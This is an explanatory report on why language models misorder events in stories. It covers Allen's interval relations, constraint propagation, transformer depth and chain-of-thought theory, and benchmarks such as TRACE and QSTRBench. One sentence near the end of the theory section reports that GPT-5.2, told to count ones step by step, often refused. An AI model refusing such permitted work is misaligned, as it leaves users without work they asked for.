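# Language models and the order of events in stories: why they fail, and whether writing a temporal graph first helps

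## Events, intervals and temporal graphs

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It answers a question by repeating that prediction. People give these models stories, case notes and news reports and ask which of two events came first, how long something lasted, or whether one event was still going on when another began. The models make mistakes even when the passage contains everything needed to answer.

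Xiong, Payani and colleagues (2024) proposed a two-step remedy in *Large Language Models Can Learn Temporal Reasoning*. The model first translates the passage into a temporal graph, an explicit record of its events and their times or relations to one another, and then answers from the graph. An analogy with people motivated the approach: they say people use a timeline of events to work through complicated questions about time.

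The proposal raises the questions of where the errors arise and whether writing an explicit graph reduces them. The answers are linked, because a model that misreads a passage will probably put the misreading into its graph, and even careful reasoning from a wrong graph gives a wrong answer.

### Events as intervals

Three sentences about an invented artist will serve as the running example.

> Mira opened her show in September. She had given up the studio in August, five months after renting it. Her course had begun in January and ended in May.

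An event is anything that happens or holds over a stretch of time, so renting a studio counts as much as opening a show. Every event has a start and an end. The computer scientist James Allen gave this idea its standard form in *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals* (1983), which takes the interval rather than the instant as the basic unit of time. He argued that events that seem instantaneous can be divided into smaller ones when examined closely. Finding a letter, for example, consists of looking at the spot where it lies and then realising that it is the letter. Instants also create a paradox when a light comes on. If the dark interval and the lit interval both include the moment of switching, the light is both on and off at that moment, and if neither includes it, the light is neither on nor off. Allen still let very short intervals stand in for points where the subject permits,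 so a historian can treat a day as a point but an engineer working on a logic circuit cannot.

In the passage about Mira, a month can serve as a time point. The passage states four months, and we can find the start of the rental by subtracting five months from August, which gives March. The course therefore runs from January to May, the studio rental from March to August, and the show from September to an unstated end. The course and the rental overlap from the later start (March) to the earlier end (May), which is two months.

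That conclusion rests on two assumptions. The first concerns how precisely the events are dated. If Mira rented the studio on 31 March and the course ended on 1 May, the two overlapped by barely a month, but if the dates were 1 March and 31 May, they overlapped by three. The second is that all five months fall in the same year. The passage doesn't give a year, and most readers assume this without noticing.

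### Narration order and chronology

The passage mentions the opening of the show, the end of the studio rental, the start of the rental, the start of the course and the end of the course, in that order. In Mira's life, the course began first, then she rented the studio, the course ended, she gave up the studio, and the show opened. Eight of the ten pairs of these five moments appear in reverse order in the text.

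Literary scholars have long separated these two orders. *Time*, an entry in the *Living Handbook of Narratology*, describes how the critic Gérard Genette distinguished the time of the story from the time of the discourse (the telling) and called a flashback an analepsis. Books 2 and 3 of Virgil's *Aeneid* are a long analepsis to events before those of book 1, as the University of Tübingen's *Time* notes.

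Ordinary narratives often do this on a smaller scale. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 360 English passages, mostly personal narratives, and recorded how every event in each passage relates to every other. When one event ended before another began, the passage narrated the two in reverse order 23.9% of the time. Only 90 of the 360 passages narrated all their events in order. A reader who assumed that events happened in the order they were told would still be right for about three in four of these pairs, which makes the assumption a tempting shortcut. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Model Temporally Grounded?*, looked instead at the unlabelled text available for training language models and found only a weak correlation between the order of sentences and the order of events.

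English marks a flashback mainly through tense and connecting words. The past perfect, as in "had given up", places an event before the moment the narrative has reached, and 300 of the 360 passages contain at least one past perfect verb. But the tense can leave the order of earlier events unclear. In Mira's case, it places both the studio and the course before the show, and only the months indicate which of those two came first.

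### Questions about order, duration and overlap

Order questions ask which of two moments came first. For example, Mira rented the studio before her course ended, since March precedes May. Duration questions ask how long an event lasted, or which of two events lasted longer. The rental lasted five months and the course four, so the rental was longer. Overlap questions ask whether two events shared any time, and sometimes how much. Xiong and colleagues test all three kinds, which they call sequencing, duration and simultaneity.

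Answering an order question takes one comparison. Comparing two durations usually takes four endpoints and two subtractions, but order alone is enough when one event lies inside the other, because the inner event must be shorter. The course and the rental only partly overlap, so comparing their durations requires their start and end times.

### The thirteen Allen relations

Allen's catalogue covers every way two intervals can lie relative to each other. In the table, $X_s$ and $X_e$ are the start and end of event X, and $Y_s$ and $Y_e$ are the start and end of event Y. The last column gives an example of X for each relation, where Y is Mira's course, which runs from January to May.

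| Relation of X to Y | Relation of Y to X | Endpoints | Example of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | after | $X_e < Y_s$ | October to December |
| meets | met by | $X_e = Y_s$ | October to January |
| overlaps | overlapped by | $X_s < Y_s < X_e < Y_e$ | December to March |
| starts | started by | $X_s = Y_s$ and $X_e < Y_e$ | January to March |
| during | contains | $Y_s < X_s$ and $X_e < Y_e$ | February to April |
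| finishes | finished by | $X_e = Y_e$ and $X_s > Y_s$ | March to May |
| equals | equals | $X_s = Y_s$ and $X_e = Y_e$ | January to May |

Two intervals X and Y can be related in 13 ways, made up of six relations, their six converses and "equals". Each endpoint of X can fall before, at or after each endpoint of Y, so four comparisons with three outcomes each give 81 combinations. As Sakhawat and colleagues note, only 13 of these are possible for intervals that start before they end, and exactly one of the 13 holds for any given pair.

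For the course and the rental, January is before March and August, and May is after March but before August, so the relation is "overlaps", with the course as X. The word has a narrower meaning here than in conversation, where two things overlap whenever they share some time. Nine of the thirteen relations involve shared time (all except before, after, meets and met by), so two events can overlap in the everyday sense when their Allen relation is, say, "during".

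### Timeline and network

There are two common ways to write a temporal graph down. A timeline lists starts and ends in chronological order. Mira's looks like this:

1. January: the course starts
2. March: the studio rental starts
3. May: the course ends
4. August: the studio rental ends
5. September: the show starts

Xiong and colleagues chose this form after experiments with several formats, and they found it useful to give the start and the end of an event separate entries. The alternative, which is Allen's, is a network. Each event is a node, and the arc between two nodes carries the relation:

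- course *overlaps* studio rental
- studio rental *before* show
- course *before* show

The arc from the course to the show is redundant because the other two arcs imply it. Composition means deriving a relation between A and C from the relations between A and B and between B and C. A network is consistent if some arrangement of intervals satisfies all its arcs. This network would be inconsistent if the arc between the course and the show were "show before course" instead.

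A timeline with dates holds more information than a network of relations. Subtracting the dates gives the two months of shared time, while the network shows only that some time was shared. Relations alone also often do not show which of two events was longer. Allen's system records durations in a separate network, in which each arc holds a range for the ratio between two lengths.

The network's advantage is that it can record partial knowledge. If we know only that Mira had given up the studio by the time her show opened, the rental may have ended earlier or at that moment, so the arc can carry both labels, "before" and "meets". Allen gives the example of two events known not to have happened at the same time. Giving each event a range of possible dates can't express this, because either the ranges allow the events to coincide or the writer has to decide which came first. Similarly, a model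 that must produce a single chronological list has to guess or omit something whenever the passage leaves an order open.

### Dated and relative time

Without the calendar months, the example reads, "Mira opened her show. She had given up the studio, five months after renting it. Her course had begun and ended." The course and the rental still precede the show, but their relation to each other is no longer specified, so the arc between them would need all thirteen labels. A writer can restore the overlap without dates by writing, "She had rented the studio while still on her course, and kept it after the course ended," although the length of the overlap can't be recovered.

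Dates place each event on a shared timeline, so a reader can order any two events by comparing their dates. With relative time, as Sakhawat and colleagues point out, an event has a position only through other events. To relate two distant events, a reader may have to work through a chain of relations between the events that connect them, and one wrong link undermines any ordering that depends on it.

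Sun, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Time Tells*, sort time expressions into absolute ("in 1995"), relative ("three years later") and event-anchored ("during the Great Depression"), and observe that real narratives mix them. The example about Mira also mixes them. Month names without a year are partial anchors, Sakhawat and colleagues' term for expressions that fix a place in a cycle but leave open which cycle.

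*It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of question answering about time, lists 28 datasets, of which 21 draw on news or on Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata. News articles carry publication dates, and encyclopedia entries contain many years, though datasets built from these sources don't always focus on dates. TORQUE, for example, is built from news but has questions about how events relate to one another. By contrast, only 22 of the 360 story passages by Sakhawat and colleagues mention a year or a day of a month, and 157 contain no calendar expression. Piryani and colleagues add that most benchmarks do not isolate skills such as ordering events or inferring durations, so a model can score well overall without being able to order the events in a story.

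Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters for accuracy. In *RUMBA* (2026), a benchmark of memory for conversations, systems given the entire dialogue scored about 30 percentage points lower on questions that rely on implicit time expressions than on those that rely on explicit ones, in both Russian and English. Sun and colleagues asked models and three people to put events from biographies in order. The people got the whole order right 56% of the time on passages with absolute dates, and between 30% and 42% of the time on mixed passages. GPT-4, now an old model, fell from 60% to 42%, while DeepSeek-Reasoner fell only from 63% to 60%. Both studies compare different items under the two conditions (Sun and colleagues used 30 dated passages and 70 mixed ones), so part of each gap may come from the items themselves. Some of the difficulty also lies in the texts, since people often got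 the order wrong too.

### Prompting and training

A prompt is the text given to a model, and prompting means steering the model through that text alone. A prompt may contain instructions or a few worked examples. It may also ask for intermediate steps before the answer, often with a phrase like "think step by step", and the steps the model writes are called a chain of thought. Reasoning models write one without being asked. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train models to do this through additional training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model gets rewards for good outputs.

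Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task, which changes the model's internal numbers. A model can translate a passage into a graph either in context or after fine-tuning. For in-context translation, the prompt contains instructions or a few passages with their graphs, and the model then writes a graph for a new passage. Fine-tuned translation uses a model that has trained on many pairs of passages and graphs. Xiong and colleagues used fine-tuning, with a synthetic dataset named TGQA, after finding that models given in-context examples made mistakes or recorded events irrelevant to the questions.

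### Reading errors and inference errors

Suppose a model wrongly answers that Mira's course was over before she rented the studio. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model made a reading error or an inference error. In a reading error, the model misreads or misses a time or relation in the text. For example, it may have recorded that the rental started in June, or recorded no start at all. The model could also have correctly recorded that the course ran from January to May and the rental from March to August, but still drawn the wrong conclusion, which is an inference error.

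The boundary is not perfectly clear. A model has to subtract to get March, so it can understand every word of "five months after renting it" and still get April. This report counts that as a reading error because the wrong month enters the graph and every later step uses it, though it could reasonably be called an arithmetic error.

An exact solver (ordinary software that derives conclusions from formal constraints without error) could take over the inference if models read stories well but infer badly. If models misread the story, the solver will start from wrong facts.

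Reading a model's chain of thought is an obvious but unreliable way to find where it went wrong. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, caution that the written steps may be a justification made up afterwards that has little connection to the computation that produced the answer. A better test is to supply a correct graph, which removes the need to read a story, and count the errors that remain. Experimenters can also collect a model's answers for every pair of events, as Sakhawat and colleagues did. When a model got the relation between events A and C wrong, they checked whether it had correctly labelled the relations between A and B and between B and C, for some event B where those two relations together determine the right answer. If it had, the model had the premises but failed to combine them.

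### Exact match and macro-F1

Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. This is reasonable for a one-word answer such as "March" but harsh for a whole sequence. A model that swapped March and May but otherwise put Mira's five moments in order would score zero, although it had nine of the ten pairs right. Kendall's τ, a common alternative, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

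*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) shows that a model can fail to sort a list of events perfectly but still place them close to their correct positions. The model consistently sorted two events correctly, sorted five correctly about half the time, and almost never got longer lists entirely right. Yet in lists of ten, events were on average fewer than two places from their correct positions.

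Macro-F1 is useful when some relations are far more common than others. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct, recall is the share of true cases that the model finds, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all labels, so a rare relation counts as much as a common one. In the passages by Sakhawat and colleagues, "before" is the correct label for 60.7% of the scored pairs. A program that ignored the text and always answered "before" would have an accuracy of 0.607. Its F1 would be 0.755 for "before" (precision 0.607, recall 1) and zero for the other twelve labels, so its macro-F1 would be 0.755 / 13 = 0.058.

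## What theory says about the work of ordering events

A story states only some of the relations between its events, and the reader has to derive the rest. Computer scientists have worked out how much computation this takes, both for ordinary software and for the kind of network inside a language model. Their results assume that the starting relations are correct, so they apply to errors in inference but not to errors in reading the text.

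### Composition

Mira's course overlaps her studio rental and ends first, and the rental ends before the show opens, so the course comes before the show. This holds whatever the dates, so "overlaps" followed by "before" always gives "before".

Other compositions leave several possible relations. Suppose Mira also started a part-time job while she was renting the studio and kept the job after the rental ended. The course overlaps the rental, and the rental overlaps the job, so the course started before the job started and ended before the job ended. But the end of the course and the start of the job can fall in any order. If she started the job in June, the course came before it. If she started it in May, the two meet, and if she started it in April, they overlap. So composing "overlaps" with "overlaps" leaves "before", "meets" and "overlaps" as possible relations.

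Some compositions rule out no relations. Composing "before" with "after", for example, leaves all 13 possible. If the course came before the show, and the show came after a trip to Lisbon, then the course and the trip both came before the show. But the trip could have come before, during or after the course, or stood in any other relation to it.

Allen published a table of these results. With "equals" included, there are 169 combinations, of which 97 give a single relation and three leave all thirteen relations possible. When either arc has several labels, the rule is to compose each label on one arc with each label on the other and take the union of the results.

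A passage with $n$ events has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of relations grows faster than the number of events. The passages by Sakhawat and colleagues have a median of 17 events, which makes 136 pairs, and the longest has 78 events, which makes 3,003. On average, 88.7% of a passage's pairs can be derived by composing two other annotated relations. A writer couldn't necessarily omit all of these, since two relations may each be derivable only with the help of the other. In the simplest case, where 78 events follow one another without overlapping, 77 statements of the form "this came before that" determine the order of all 3,003 pairs.

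### Constraint propagation

Software can carry out these derivations with a method called constraint propagation. Allen's illustration is a very short story. Someone touches a switch to turn on a light. John is not in the room at that moment, but he is there later, when the light goes out. The three intervals are the touch, the light and John's stay, and the derivation goes like this:

1. The light comes on during the touch or just as it ends, so the touch *overlaps* or *meets* the light. John was absent during the touch, so the touch is *before*, *meets*, is *met by* or is *after* his stay.
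2. Composing the arc from the light to the touch with the arc from the touch to the stay leaves nine possible relations between the light and the stay. "During", "finishes", "overlapped by" and "met by" drop out.
3. John's presence when the light went out means that the light *overlaps*, *starts* or is *during* his stay. Only "overlaps" and "starts" are also among the nine. "During" would put John in the room just before the light came on, while someone was touching the switch.
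4. The arc from the light to the stay is now shorter, so the arc from the touch to the stay needs another look. Going through the light gives before, meets or overlaps. Of these, only "before" and "meets" were on the original list of four.
5. A further round of compositions removes nothing, and the procedure stops.

John therefore came in after the touch had ended, or at the moment it ended. No sentence in the story states this.

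A network is path-consistent when no group of three events allows any further label to be removed. Reaching that state takes a computer little work. Each arc starts with at most 13 labels and can only lose them, and each loss requires a check against every other event. Vilain, Kautz and van Beek showed in *Constraint Propagation Algorithms for Temporal Reasoning* that the total work for $n$ events grows at most as $n^3$. A passage with 17 events has 680 groups of three, and one with 78 events has 76,076.

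The method is weak because it looks at only three events at a time. Vilain and colleagues give an example with four moments, in which A is no later than B or C, B and C are no later than D, and B and C are different moments. Propagation concludes only that A is no later than D, but A must be strictly earlier, because if A and D coincided, B and C would have to coincide too. Allen printed a worse case, a network in which any three events fit together but no arrangement satisfies the whole.

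### Either-or facts and endpoint comparisons

Probably no algorithm can quickly find every consequence of a network that may contain any of Allen's labels in any combination. Vilain and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a network is consistent is NP-hard. A fast method for deciding this would also give fast methods for a huge family of logic and scheduling problems, and nobody has found a fast method for any of the hardest of these.

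The proof turns logic puzzles into timelines. Each statement in the puzzle becomes an event that must fall either before a fixed middle interval, if the statement is false, or after it, if the statement is true. A condition such as "P or Q or R" becomes a set of relations that allows at most two of the three events before the middle, so at least one of the statements must be true. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the events can be ordered in a way that satisfies every relation. All the difficulty comes from facts of the form "before or after", because each one doubles the number of arrangements to consider.

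Definite relations don't cause this trouble. "X overlaps Y" breaks down into comparisons of endpoints that must all hold. To test a network of such relations, a program merges equal endpoints and draws an arrow from each earlier endpoint to each later one. The network is consistent if the arrows form no cycle. Some uncertain relations also translate into comparisons. In another example from Vilain and colleagues, John starts his newspaper before his coffee and finishes the paper before the coffee is gone, but he may or may not have put the paper down before the first sip. The relation is "before, meets or overlaps", and the translation leaves out the comparison between the end of the paper and the start of the coffee. For relations of this kind, propagation finds every consequence. If the network also contains facts of the form "these two moments differ", a variant that examines four points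 at a time still finds every consequence, and its work grows with $n^4$.

The thirteen relations can form $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ different sets of labels. Nebel and Bürckert (1995), in *Reasoning about Temporal Relations*, identified a family of about a tenth of these sets, including all thirteen single relations, for which path consistency correctly decides whether a network is consistent. They also proved, with the help of a computer search through a few thousand cases, that adding any other set to the family makes the problem intractable, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

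Ordinary stories contain facts from beyond the boundary. John's absence during the touch is one, since his stay could have come either before or after it. But five such facts allow at most 32 combinations, and a program can try them all. NP-hardness concerns networks that grow without limit, so it is unlikely to explain a mistake about a one-page story.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

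Nobody programmed language models to run Allen's algorithm. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass a text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text can collect information from other positions. The last layer produces one token (a word or a piece of a word). The number of rounds of collecting information before that token is therefore the same however long the story is.

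When a story places events relative to one another, we can draw an arrow from each earlier moment to each later one that the story links it to. A came before Z if a path of arrows leads from A to Z. Computer scientists call the problem of finding whether such a path exists reachability, or directed graph connectivity. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve this problem for graphs of every size. The result depends on standard but unproved conjectures, which say roughly that some problems need more successive rounds of work as the input grows, however much work each round does in parallel.

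A single chain is enough to cause the problem. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses a problem called ORD, in which the input gives each item's immediate successor and the task is to decide the order of two items. ORD is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a very small working memory, and a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve it if the same sort of conjecture holds. It closely resembles reading a story told as "this happened just before that" and saying which of two distant events came first.

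The phrase "of every size" matters, though, because a fixed number of layers can still handle graphs up to a certain size. Layers can join short paths into longer ones, doubling the reach with each round. A path of at most $2^{k+1}$ arrows leads from vertex $i$ to vertex $j$ exactly when paths of at most $2^k$ arrows lead from $i$ to some vertex and from that vertex to $j$. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses this principle to build a transformer that needs $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers for $n$ vertices. With 32 layers, as in some small models, it handles up to 128 vertices, and with 80 layers it handles about 2.1 billion. If every event contributes a start and an end, a passage with 17 events has 34 vertices and needs 30 layers, and one with 78 events has 156 vertices and needs 34. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (Tian, Chen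 and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. It puts the longest chain of steps that $L$ attention layers can complete in one pass between $2^{L-1}-1$ and $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$. Six layers would then allow at least 31 steps, more than the 16 links in a sequence of 17 events.

So depth alone doesn't seem to rule out stories of ordinary length. But these constructions were made by hand, and the one by Merrill and Sabharwal makes the task easier by assuming an input format that nobody uses for stories. The input is a complete table of which vertex has an arrow to which, followed by $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, or 39,304 tokens for 34 vertices and about 3.8 million for 156.

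Training also does not always find the efficient solution. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a small transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, trained on reachability questions with paths of one to five arrows. Given enough repetitions, it was perfect on paths of up to eight arrows, but at ten its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. It also needed about one repetition per arrow, whereas joining paths by doubling would need only three repetitions for eight arrows. Merrill and Sabharwal got a better result on a different task, keeping track of a running sequence of permutations. The depth their trained models needed grew with the logarithm of the input length, at a rate close to the one their theory gave.

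### What written steps add

Each token that a model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so writing lengthens the computation. How much it helps depends on how much the model writes. In their 2023 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, directed reachability stays out of reach. With steps in proportion to the square of the length, a transformer can run a standard search algorithm and solve it. With any polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. (The positive results assume a slight generalisation of the usual architecture.)

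In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) assume a different bottleneck. Wherever we cut the input, only a fixed amount of information can pass from the earlier part to the later part. It consists of a short summary, made without knowing what follows, and a few tokens that the later part looks up. A long enough list of arrows has more possible first halves than the summary has values. Two different first halves must then give the same summary, and some continuation will require different answers for them. By extending this argument to every written step, they prove that the number of reasoning tokens needed for reachability grows at least in proportion to the number of arrows.

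Their experiments fit the theory. They tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, on graphs with 5 to 101 vertices, using 500 graphs at each size. With reasoning off, its accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing as the graphs grew. With reasoning on, at any setting, it was nearly perfect, and its use of reasoning tokens grew roughly in line with the size of the graph. They also turned internal reasoning off and asked the model to write out its steps in a set number of words. Budgets of 50 and 100 words recovered part of the lost accuracy, and 200 words were enough for near-perfect answers at 101 vertices. A story with 17 events therefore needs only a short written working.

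### What a temporal graph could save

A graph that a model derives from a passage adds no information to it, and neither does propagation. Nebel and Bürckert point out that propagation produces a network logically equivalent to the original. Both steps do change how much work remains. A timeline of the 78-event passage has 156 entries, and a reader can determine any of the 3,003 relations by finding four entries and comparing their positions. Tomlinson and colleagues class looking up an item by its position as easy, meaning that it fits within the limits of a single step.

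This works only if the graph stores derived results. A list of relations copied in narration order is also a temporal graph, but the model still has to do the whole search. An intermediate form gives each event a pointer to the next one. Tomlinson and colleagues show that following such pointers takes one written token per link, however long the rest of the input is. A timeline goes further because sorting the events completes the search in advance.

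A full timeline also saves more work when a model has to answer many questions about the same passage. For a single question, the model can write out just the chain that connects the two events and ignore the other 135 pairs. Allen described the same trade-off for software, which can either search long chains whenever a question arrives or use more space to store every relation beforehand. The theorems concern only the number of written steps, whatever their format, so they give no reason to expect a timeline to work better than an ordinary chain of thought that does the same derivations.

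Theory suggests that a graph should help most when a story gives times relative to other events. Ordering two events can then require a long series of inferences, which a graph can replace with a lookup. If the events are dated, the model can compare the dates directly, so a graph saves little beyond having to find them again.

These results don't establish what limits a real model on a story with 17 events. The network's depth looks sufficient in theory, yet GPT-5.2 without reasoning failed on graphs of modest size. The cause could be the narrow channel that Tomlinson and colleagues describe, or training that never produced the efficient method. Models also don't always use a method they are capable of using. When Tomlinson and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to count the ones in a string step by step, it often refused or jumped to a wrong total. And since all these results assume a finished set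 of arrows, a model could meet the conditions of every theorem and still fail on a story because it misread "had given up". Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy falls as puzzles gain events and harder relations, but any of these explanations could account for that decline.

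## Tests on invented facts with no story to interpret

Some tests give a model a list of explicit facts, such as "A overlaps B" or "E5: July 2023 to May 2024", and ask questions about them. The model has no flashbacks or tenses to interpret, so a wrong answer is usually an inference error. (In the passages by Sakhawat and colleagues, the model has to work out the relations from prose.) These tests don't isolate inference completely, because the model still has to find the relevant facts in a list that can be hundreds of lines long.

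Most test designers invent the facts or remove the names from real ones, because a model might otherwise answer from memory. *Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the head coaches of Chelsea Football Club. The researchers gave Gemini Advanced, a Google model of the time, each coach's dates and asked who came before Pochettino. It correctly named Frank Lampard, who had a second spell from April to June 2023. When they replaced the names with codes, it overlooked the second spell of E2 (Lampard) and answered E4, whose term had ended in April.

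### Composing two relations

Composition is the smallest inference about intervals. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tested 32 models on every entry in Allen's composition table. The prompt defines the thirteen relations in words, states how x relates to y and y to z, and asks for all possible relations between x and z. An answer is correct only if it lists exactly the right set. There are thousands of possible sets, so a guess is very unlikely to be right. Another 26 questions ask for each relation's converse and its neighbours, which are the relations it can turn into next if one interval gradually shifts or stretches. For example, the only neighbour of "before" is "meets".

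GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, did best. At high reasoning effort, it answered 193, 193 and 192 of the 195 questions correctly in three runs. Six of its seven mistakes concerned neighbours, and the seventh was its only mistake in 507 compositions. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a derivation with 20 compositions would be entirely correct about 96% of the time. A strong reasoning model's mistakes on longer problems are therefore unlikely to come from getting individual entries in Allen's table wrong.

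GPT-5.2 also handled questions about the length of events as well as their order. Cohn and Blackwell included an extension of Allen's system that also records which interval is longer. "Before" splits into three relations, since the earlier event can be shorter, longer or equally long, while "during" stays whole because an event inside another must be shorter. This makes 25 relations and 625 compositions. In three runs, GPT-5.2 got nine of 1,875 wrong. Weaker models sometimes answered with impossible relations. One of these, in which an interval lies inside another but is longer than it, appeared 174 times across all models, though never in GPT-5.2's answers.

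Accuracy depended heavily on how much a model wrote before answering. The full benchmark has 1,806 questions, about half of them on spatial relations. GPT-5 wrote an average of 4,149 tokens per question and got 90% right. Its successor GPT-5.1, which sets its own reasoning length, averaged 24 tokens and got 22% right. This fits the theoretical result that writing out steps extends what a transformer can compute, although the two models may differ in other ways.

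Allen's table has been in print since 1983, so a model could in principle reproduce it from memory. To test for this, Cohn and Blackwell gave o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from December 2024, a version in which made-up seven-letter words replaced the names of the relations. Its accuracy hardly changed. It did worse when they replaced the verbal definitions with rows of letters showing how the intervals lie. So o1 could apply definitions it had just been given, provided they were in ordinary language.

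### Puzzles with up to sixteen events

A question about a set of events may require several compositions, and the model has to identify which ones. Zhou and colleagues built a puzzle generator called TRACE to measure how well models perform as the number of events grows.

The generator represents each puzzle as a constraint graph whose edges are the relations given to the model. It first connects the events in a random tree. Any choice of relations on a tree is consistent, because a contradiction needs a closed loop and a tree has none. The generator then adds edges, starting with the least connected events, and keeps each one only if the graph stays path-consistent. It stops when about half of all pairs have a stated relation. Constraint propagation then finds the remaining pairs for which the stated relations leave only one possibility, and the questions come from these pairs.

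In a small puzzle, the facts might be "A after C" and "B during C", and the question might be "Is A after B?" The answer is yes, because B lies inside C and C ends before A starts.

Zhou and colleagues define the difficulty of a puzzle with $n$ events as

$$D = n^{1.75} \times \bar{w},$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight of the stated relations. "Equals" has a weight of 0.8, because it merges two events into one. "Before" and "after" weigh 1.0, and "meets" and "met by" 1.1. "Starts", "finishes" and their converses weigh 1.5, while "overlaps", "during" and their converses weigh 2.0. The average over all thirteen is 1.46. Zhou and colleagues chose the exponent so that the smallest useful puzzle, with three events and two facts, would have a difficulty of 10, since $3^{1.75} \times 1.46 \approx 10$. With sixteen events, $16^{1.75}$ is 128, which gives a difficulty of about 187.

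They generated 200 questions at each of six levels, or 1,200 in all. The easiest level has three events and two stated relations, and the hardest has sixteen events and about 60 relations. Scores fell steadily as difficulty rose, with an average correlation of −0.96 across the eight models. This supports only the part of the formula based on the number of events. Dividing each level's difficulty by $n^{1.75}$ gives an average weight between 1.37 and 1.49, so the levels differ almost entirely in the number of events, and the results don't test whether "overlaps" is twice as hard as "before".

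More events also don't necessarily mean longer chains. At the hardest level, when two events have no stated relation to each other, about four other events typically have stated relations to both. A model can therefore probably answer many questions by combining only a few facts, and much of its work is finding those facts among the 60.

### Scores with and without the step check

The models worked without tools or solvers. Each had to list its steps, each giving the relation between two events, and then answer yes or no. A program then checked each step against what the full network implies. Zhou and colleagues count an answer as true reasoning only if it is correct and every step passes.

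By that measure, GPT-5-mini fell from 93.5% with three events to 72.5% with sixteen. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 75.5% at the hardest level and had the best average across all six levels, 83%. Both models were capable, but neither was its maker's strongest. Four of the others were small or mid-sized open models trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The table shows results at the hardest level for six of the eight models, and its last column is the sum of the previous two.

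| Model | Right answer, all steps valid | Right answer, at least one invalid step | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.5% | 22.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72.5% | 15.0% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.5% | 2.0% | 62.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 29.5% | 23.5% | 53.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 20.5% | 31.0% | 51.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.5% | 24.5% | 40.0% |

The last column shows a different result for the best models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 97.5% of the hardest questions correctly. GPT-5-mini's share of right answers fell from 98% at the easiest level to 87.5% at the hardest, half the drop in its true reasoning score.

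The mid-sized models most often gave right answers with invalid steps. Averaged over the six levels, the model with 14 billion parameters (internal numbers) did this on 28% of questions, and the 32-billion one on 26%. About two in five of the smaller model's right answers had invalid steps. Zhou and colleagues call this spurious guessing, and guessing surely accounts for some of it, since random answers to yes-or-no questions are right half the time. The balance of answers could also make guessing easier. For each pair of events, the generator writes thirteen questions, one per relation, and the answer to twelve of them is no. If the 1,200 questions kept that proportion, a model that always answered no would be right 92% of the time.

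The step check also rejects some valid reasoning. A step passes only if it gives exactly the set of relations that the whole network allows. Suppose the facts include "X overlaps Y" and "Y overlaps Z". A model can correctly conclude that X is before, meets or overlaps Z. If other facts in the puzzle narrow this to "before", the check marks the step as invalid, even though it follows from those two facts and is enough to answer "Is X after Z?" with no.

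Notation causes a similar problem. In one puzzle, GPT-5-mini wrote that the start of C was less than the start of G, using abbreviations from the prompt's own definitions of the relations. Zhou and colleagues class this as a hallucination because the instructions allow statements only about whole events, using the thirteen relations. But comparing endpoints is a standard way to solve such puzzles, and the statement may well have been true.

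The check can also be too lenient. A list that only repeats the given facts passes because every fact is valid, so a lucky guess after such a list counts as true reasoning. A model can also write only valid steps and still give the wrong final answer, as the two smallest models did on 8% to 9% of questions. The true reasoning score is therefore a rough measure of how well a model shows its work in the required format. The plain answer score is probably the better guide to how often a user would get a wrong answer.

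### How the models failed

Zhou and colleagues sorted the readable outputs that had a wrong answer or an invalid step into three groups. Direct inference errors, in which a model draws the wrong conclusion from the facts, were the most common for every model. They made up half of the smallest Qwen model's failures and 96% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Some of the errors counted against Claude were probably the partial but sound conclusions described above, since its final answers were often right.

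In the second group, called reasoning stagnation, the model rephrases or reorders the facts at length without getting closer to an answer. This accounted for about 18% of the smallest Qwen model's failures and 9% of GPT-5-mini's. The rest involved events or relations that the prompt doesn't define, such as "cannot overlap". These made up 32% of failures for the smallest Qwen model and 17% for DeepSeek-R1, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had none.

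Other outputs had no readable answer. Small and mid-sized models often got stuck in loops. One repeated that the end of event I was the end of event K until it reached the token limit. Zhou and colleagues inspected 20 unreadable outputs from each model that had any. Loops accounted for 15 to 19 of the 20 for each of the four imitation models, and all 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In DeepSeek-R1's 20, the reasoning was making progress but was too long to finish.

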